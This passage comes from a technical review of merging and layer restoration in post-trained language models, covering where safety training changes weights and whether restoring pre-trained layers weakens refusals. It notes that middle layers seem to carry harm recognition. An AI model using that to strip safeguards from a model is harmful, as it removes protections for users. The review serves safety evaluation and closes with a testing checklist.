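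The two studies also use different models, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in both. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later, with different post-training. Splitting Qwen2.5-7B after its twelfth layer restores the same 16 layers as Zhang and colleagues' reported choice, but Sumita and colleagues also take the final output step from the pre-trained model. Running Qwen2.5-7B in both set-ups, with and without the template, would help separate the effect of the prompts from that of the layers. It might also show which of the two Qwen rows is wrong.

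In both studies, variety of meaning came back when layers above roughly the lowest third returned to their pre-trained weights. Restoring only the lower layers did little for variety in one study and made the wording less varied in the other. For a chat model that has to follow instructions, the middle layers are the better place to start, because only Zhang and colleagues tested their models in the format that people use. Sumita and colleagues warn that their merges may also lose some safety behaviour.

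### Do swapped layers bring back tested skills?

Two other studies swapped layers and measured the effect on skills, but both concern supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, exchanged blocks of layers between pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of several models. Swapping the lowest fifth of the layers in the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 lowered its share of right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.001. Swapping the highest fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

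These changes are tiny. The exam has about 14,000 questions, so even if the researchers used all of them, the standard error of a single score would be about 0.004. They say the same pattern appeared across several models and tests, which makes it more believable, but a gain of a third of a percentage point has little practical use. Fine-tuning may have done little damage to this kind of knowledge, leaving little to restore.

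Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a larger effect in the layers that had seemed not to matter. He asked models whether German textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. His scores can be read as the chance that a model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored about 62 per cent before fine-tuning and 49 per cent after it. Returning the lowest 8 of its 32 layers to their pre-trained weights raised the score to 66 per cent.

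The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 47 per cent before fine-tuning and 36 after. Restoring the lowest 16 layers raised the score to 50, which is still only chance level. Laubrock points out that near chance, a small disturbance can reorder the texts. In Apertus, the reversed merge, with fine-tuned layers below and pre-trained ones above, did worse than both of its source models. As a control, Laubrock swapped layers on a question about simple facts that fine-tuning had barely affected, and the merged models scored about the same as their sources.

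Restoring the lower layers did almost nothing for variety in Zhang and colleagues' models but recovered a specific judgment in Apertus. Both results can be true, since different abilities may rely on different layers. A search tuned for variety could therefore miss the layers that hold a lost skill.

Such a search could also undo useful changes from post-training. Laubrock found that several pre-trained models were bad at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and that post-training fixed this. In the two models where he traced the fix by swapping layers, it came from the weights of the middle layers, the region that Zhang and colleagues restore in Llama and Gemma. Zhang and colleagues' tests include no statements like these, so they would not show whether a restored model had become worse at judging them.

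## Where does preference training act, and can restoring layers undo its safety effects?

Safety training seems to change a model's middle layers the most. Zhang and colleagues returned middle layers to their pre-trained weights to make their models' answers more varied, which may also weaken the models' refusals of harmful requests. The size of that effect is unknown, because the tests described so far cover only variety, quality and maths. Measurements do show that uniform averaging reduces safety somewhat.

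It is harder to say where preference training itself acts. One small experiment points to the middle layers and another to the lowest. Much of the other evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, without RLHF or DPO.

### Which layers move most

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, wanted to combine a model trained for a language with one trained for safety. They used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each base model, they trained one copy per language on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and one more copy on 2,000 English examples of safe answers.

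They then measured how far each layer had moved relative to its original size:

n = ‖W_tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a set of weights. Dividing a layer's n by the total over all layers gives p, the layer's share of the change. The shares add up to 1, so they show where a kind of training concentrated its changes but not how large those changes were. They can therefore be used to compare copies that had very different amounts of training.

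In Llama, safety training put more of its change in the middle layers, and language training put more in the lowest and highest layers. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili. All four comparisons use the same safety-trained copy, so the differences between languages come from the language training. The evidence about where safety training acts therefore comes from one training run per starting model.

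The size of a change is also an imperfect guide to its effect. In the noise-baseline study described earlier, random changes as large as those from real post-training broke a model that the real changes had improved.

### Choosing layers from the difference

Shin and Hwang used the shares to build a merged model without further training. For each layer they computed

d = p_safety − p_language

If d is above 0.001, the merged model uses the safety-trained copy of that layer. If d is below −0.001, it uses the language-trained copy. Otherwise it averages the two equally. In a 32-layer model the average share is about 0.031, so the threshold is only about 3% of a typical share. A layer with shares of 0.036 and 0.029 comes from the safety copy, while one with 0.0315 and 0.0310 is an even blend. A finer version applies the same rule separately to each layer's self-attention and feed-forward network.

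The researchers compared the rule with several ways of merging. Task arithmetic adds the changes from both kinds of training throughout the model. A fixed swap takes the lowest eight and highest four layers of Llama from the language copy and the other 20 from the safety copy. The table gives Llama's average scores across the languages tested. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests in several languages, MMMLU is a multilingual exam, and MGSM is a set of school maths problems.

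| Model | Unsafe on MultiJail (%), Gemma judge | Unsafe on MultiJail (%), Qwen judge | MMMLU (%) | MGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either training | 46.0 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 51.5 |
| Language training only | 53.9 | 37.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Safety training only | 24.2 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 48.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 34.9 | 23.0 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Fixed layer swap | 31.5 | 21.2 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Layers chosen by d | 31.4 | 18.7 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

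Choosing layers by d gave fewer unsafe answers than merging the whole model, with about the same skill. The skill differences are too small to rank the merging methods. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so an average over four languages has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The adaptive rule's advantage over the fixed swap is less convincing. According to the Gemma judge, nearly all of it came from Korean, where unsafe answers fell from 23.6 per cent with the fixed swap to 12.8 per cent with the adaptive rule. They rose from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent in Bengali and from 40.8 to 48.8 per cent in Swahili. Shin and Hwang argue that the unclear pattern in those two languages shows the need for a rule that adapts to each language, but the adaptive rule did worse than the fixed one there on this judge's scores.

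The merge also had little language skill to preserve. Language training lowered Llama's average scores on both MMMLU and MGSM, and the safety-trained copy scored about the same as the language-trained one. In Qwen3, English safety training barely changed the average rate of unsafe answers in the other languages (41.4 per cent before and 41.3 after, as scored by the Gemma judge), so the merge had little safety improvement to transfer.

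The two judges sometimes disagree widely. For Llama with layers chosen by d, the Gemma judge rated 48.8 per cent of the Swahili answers unsafe, while the Qwen judge rated 13.6 per cent unsafe. Shin and Hwang compared both judges with human labels on 50 harmful prompts per language. In Swahili, the Gemma judge agreed with the human labels 64 per cent of the time and the Qwen judge 70 per cent.

### Moving activations between models

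Changes in weights show which layers training altered, but not which of those changes affect behaviour. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) looked for the layers that affect behaviour by copying activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, from one model into another. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-following version, which have 16 layers each, and tested them on 80 pairs of answers from the public helpfulness and harmlessness data.

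For each pair, Chaudhury measured the margin by which a model favours the answer people preferred:

margin = log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)

A margin of 2 means the model assigns the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability of the other. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model, and measured how much the margin changed. Copying activations from the middle layers raised the margin most, with a peak at layer 8 (counting from zero). Early and late layers had little effect. Replacing activations with random noise, or with the base model's own, left the margin almost unchanged.

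The small effect of swapping late-layer activations is puzzling. If the swap covers every token, copying the top layer's output activations into the base model passes on nearly everything the tuned model has computed, so the base model should have about the same margin as the tuned one. The small effect suggests that the swap covered only some tokens, or that the tuned model's margin is not much larger than the base model's. Chaudhury does not specify which tokens the swap covered.

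A second analysis is weaker support than it looks. Chaudhury used LASSO, a regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' activations in each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance was associated with a smaller effect. When predictors are strongly correlated, as neighbouring layers probably are, LASSO often keeps one more or less arbitrarily.

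The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training. One caption labels the tuned model "DPO", but the methods section describes it as trained with supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhury acknowledges the limits of using one pair of small models and part of one dataset.

### Following a harmful request through the layers

Two other papers also point to the middle layers, based on how aligned models process harmful requests. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the fact that the last token of a prompt belongs to the chat template, so it enters the network as the same vector whether the request is harmless or malicious. The model answers one request and refuses the other, so its layers must make those vectors differ. The paper reports that a run of middle layers matters most for recognising malicious requests.

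*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares pairs of prompts at every layer to find where models begin to separate malicious requests from normal ones. Some pairs contain two normal requests, and others contain a normal one and a malicious one. In the lower layers, both kinds of pair are equally similar. From the middle layers on, the mixed pairs become much less similar, and the gap between the two kinds then levels off. This pattern appeared in all the aligned models tested.

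The prompts may exaggerate the gap. The normal ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones come from jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into answering, so the two groups probably differ in style as well as harm. A pre-trained model may also separate them somewhat, so the gap does not measure how much preference training contributed. Still, the gap suggests that changing the middle layers could affect a model's ability to tell which requests to refuse.

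### Training only the lowest or the highest layers

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, found that the lowest layers matter most. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations and ran DPO on a few layers at a time, keeping the others frozen. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The rows for no layers and all layers come from the paper's main results.

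| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 3.6 |
| Highest 1 | 4.87 | 8.2 |
| Highest 3 | 4.96 | 10.4 |
| Lowest 1 | 13.93 | 24.8 |
| Lowest 3 | 15.51 | 25.3 |
| All 32 | 15.02 | 26.2 |

Training the lowest layer alone produced nearly all the gain from training the whole model. A change there affects every layer above it, while a change in the top layer can only adjust the final output.

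But this does not mean that ordinary DPO makes its important changes in the lowest layers, because the experiment shows what one layer can learn when the others are frozen. Zhu and colleagues also tested only the two ends of the network, so the result does not rule out the middle layers. The four runs on the lowest or highest layers all used the same learning rate, which may not suit every layer, while the run on all 32 layers used the best of several settings. In another of their experiments, on Qwen2.5-7B, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the AlpacaEval win rate of full DPO from 22.3 to 6.8 per cent.

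The result need not conflict with the activation studies. If DPO changes only the lowest layer, activations in the middle layers will still change because those layers receive different input. Swapping activations could then have its largest effect in the middle layers, even though their weights did not change. One could test where DPO works best by training the lowest, middle and highest thirds of a model separately, tuning the learning rate for each.

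Zhu and colleagues also show that a change at the bottom of the network can cause an alignment tax. They inserted a copy of the lowest layer below the original network, trained only that copy with DPO, and combined the model's token scores with and without it, using a setting λ to control how strongly the new layer counts. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2 in Qwen2.5-7B, the score for the first reply in a conversation rose from 8.17 to 8.51, but the score for the second fell from 7.53 to 5.58. They attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. The second-reply score did not fall steadily in their other three models.

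Like averaging, reducing λ recovers the lost skill without retraining, but it requires extra storage and slows the model down. The researchers warn that combining the two paths inside the early layers, rather than at the output, often made the model repeat exclamation marks.

### Merging only the layers that drifted

Choosing which layers to merge can also protect safety. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, that fine-tuning an aligned model on maths or medical questions makes it answer more harmful requests. They train a second copy of the model on examples of safe answers. They then find the layers where fine-tuning departed from the directions that alignment had used, and blend only those layers with the safe copy.

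Their test begins with what alignment changed in a layer, V = W_aligned − W_pre-trained. Write ΔW for the change that fine-tuning made to the same layer. The test is:

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(ΔW, C·ΔW)

Multiplying by C emphasises the part of ΔW that lies along the directions in V. A score ρ close to 1 means that fine-tuning changed the layer mostly along those directions. The method blends layers whose ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

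The table gives results after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The whole-model merge is an earlier method that averages every layer with the original instruction-tuned model. DirectHarm is a set of harmful requests, and the scores are the share of answers that an automatic judge flagged as unsafe.

| Model | GSM8K (%): fine-tuned | whole merge | SafeMERGE | DirectHarm unsafe (%): original | fine-tuned | whole merge | SafeMERGE |
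|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept the maths gains and gave fewer unsafe answers than the whole-model merge in every comparison. Scores on IFEval and MMLU hardly moved. But these results don't isolate the effect of selecting layers, because SafeMERGE also blends with a specially safety-trained copy, while the whole-model merge uses the original model. Three of the four merged models are safer than their originals, which probably reflects the extra safety training. Varying the threshold gives better evidence for selecting layers, since blending more layers made the models safer but worse at the task.

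Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by how far their weights had moved. This cut unsafe answers in Llama-3.1 to 17.4 per cent, but maths accuracy fell to 42.1, far below the 73.8 that the original model scored without any maths training. A badly chosen threshold may explain part of the drop, but the result is still a reason not to rely on distance alone when deciding which layers to restore.

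Their score would not work for that decision either. It cannot detect changes opposed to the safety direction, although they describe it as detecting both unrelated and opposed changes. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses C·ΔW, so the angle between them stays the same. Returning a layer to its pre-trained weights changes it by exactly −V, which gets the same score as V, the alignment change itself.

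Comparing ΔW directly with V would detect the reversal, but the result would be −1 for every layer averaged with the pre-trained model, however small the step. This comparison could not distinguish a harmless restoration from a harmful one, so a developer has to test the model's answers.

### Do restored or averaged layers keep refusals?

Lin and colleagues report HMA's average reward, which can hide a loss of refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the prompts are harmful. If the reward rises by 0.05 on the harmless prompts and falls by 0.95 on the harmful ones, the average does not change. Similarly, if few of the answers used to fit HMA's ratios are refusals, little in the fit favours preserving the layers that produce refusals.

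Uniform averaging can undo much of a model's safety improvement. In Sun and colleagues' Llama model, averaging kept only 40 per cent of the safety gain from DPO. In Hu and colleagues' Gemma model, moving a tenth of the way back to the pre-trained weights removed about two-thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen.

The risk also depends on which earlier checkpoint is used. Restoration uses the pre-trained model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while HMA's starting model may already refuse many of them. Restoration therefore probably carries more risk than HMA for each layer changed.

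The choice of layers could also increase the risk. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues restore layers 13 to 18, counting from one. These are all among layers 9 to 28, which Shin and Hwang's fixed swap takes from the safety-trained copy of the same model. The random-character search that chose the restored layers would not have detected a loss of refusals.

Sumita and colleagues warn that their merges "may not fully retain the safety behavior" of the aligned model because of the pre-trained upper layers. If recognising harm depends mainly on the middle layers, the position of the split should matter a great deal, because a high split leaves those layers aligned but a low split replaces them along with the upper ones. The researchers did not test safety in their own experiments, but they recommend testing it before using a merged model.

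If safety depends on the middle layers, averaging only the lowest layers, as in Lin and colleagues' early experiment, might leave refusals mostly intact. Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because small changes to the lowest layers had large effects on which answers a judge preferred. Measuring refusals after averaging the lower, middle and upper layers separately would test this directly.

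### Tests before using a merged model

A merged model needs the same tests as a newly trained one, because its combination of weights has never been through training or review. Testers should run the merged model, the aligned model and the earlier checkpoint side by side, with the chat template and temperature that users will have. The main tests are:

- **Direct harmful requests.** DirectHarm and HexPhi, another set of harmful prompts, are suitable. The merged model should give no more unsafe answers than the aligned one.
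- **Jailbreaks.** A model can refuse a plain request and still answer a disguised one. Djuhera and colleagues left these attacks out, so their results do not cover them.
- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous.** A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first two tests.
- **Every language the model will serve.** By the Gemma judge, Shin and Hwang's safety-trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 0.6 per cent of English prompts but 24.2 per cent on average in the other four languages.
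- **Longer conversations and general skills.** IFEval and MMLU cover general skills, and multi-turn tests could catch losses like the one in Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model.

One automatic judge is not enough. Djuhera and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second judge and found similar trends, but the Swahili results show how far two judges can differ. Human annotators should label a sample of answers in each language, including some that both judges marked safe.

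The number of prompts limits what a safety test can show. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 400 harmful requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the aligned model gives unsafe answers 10 per cent of the time and the merged model 13 per cent, testing each on 400 prompts would not reliably detect the difference.

Developers should also keep the final safety prompts out of the search for ratios. A search over 15 blends will favour any blend that happened to do well on the scoring prompts, so the chosen blend should be tested on new ones.
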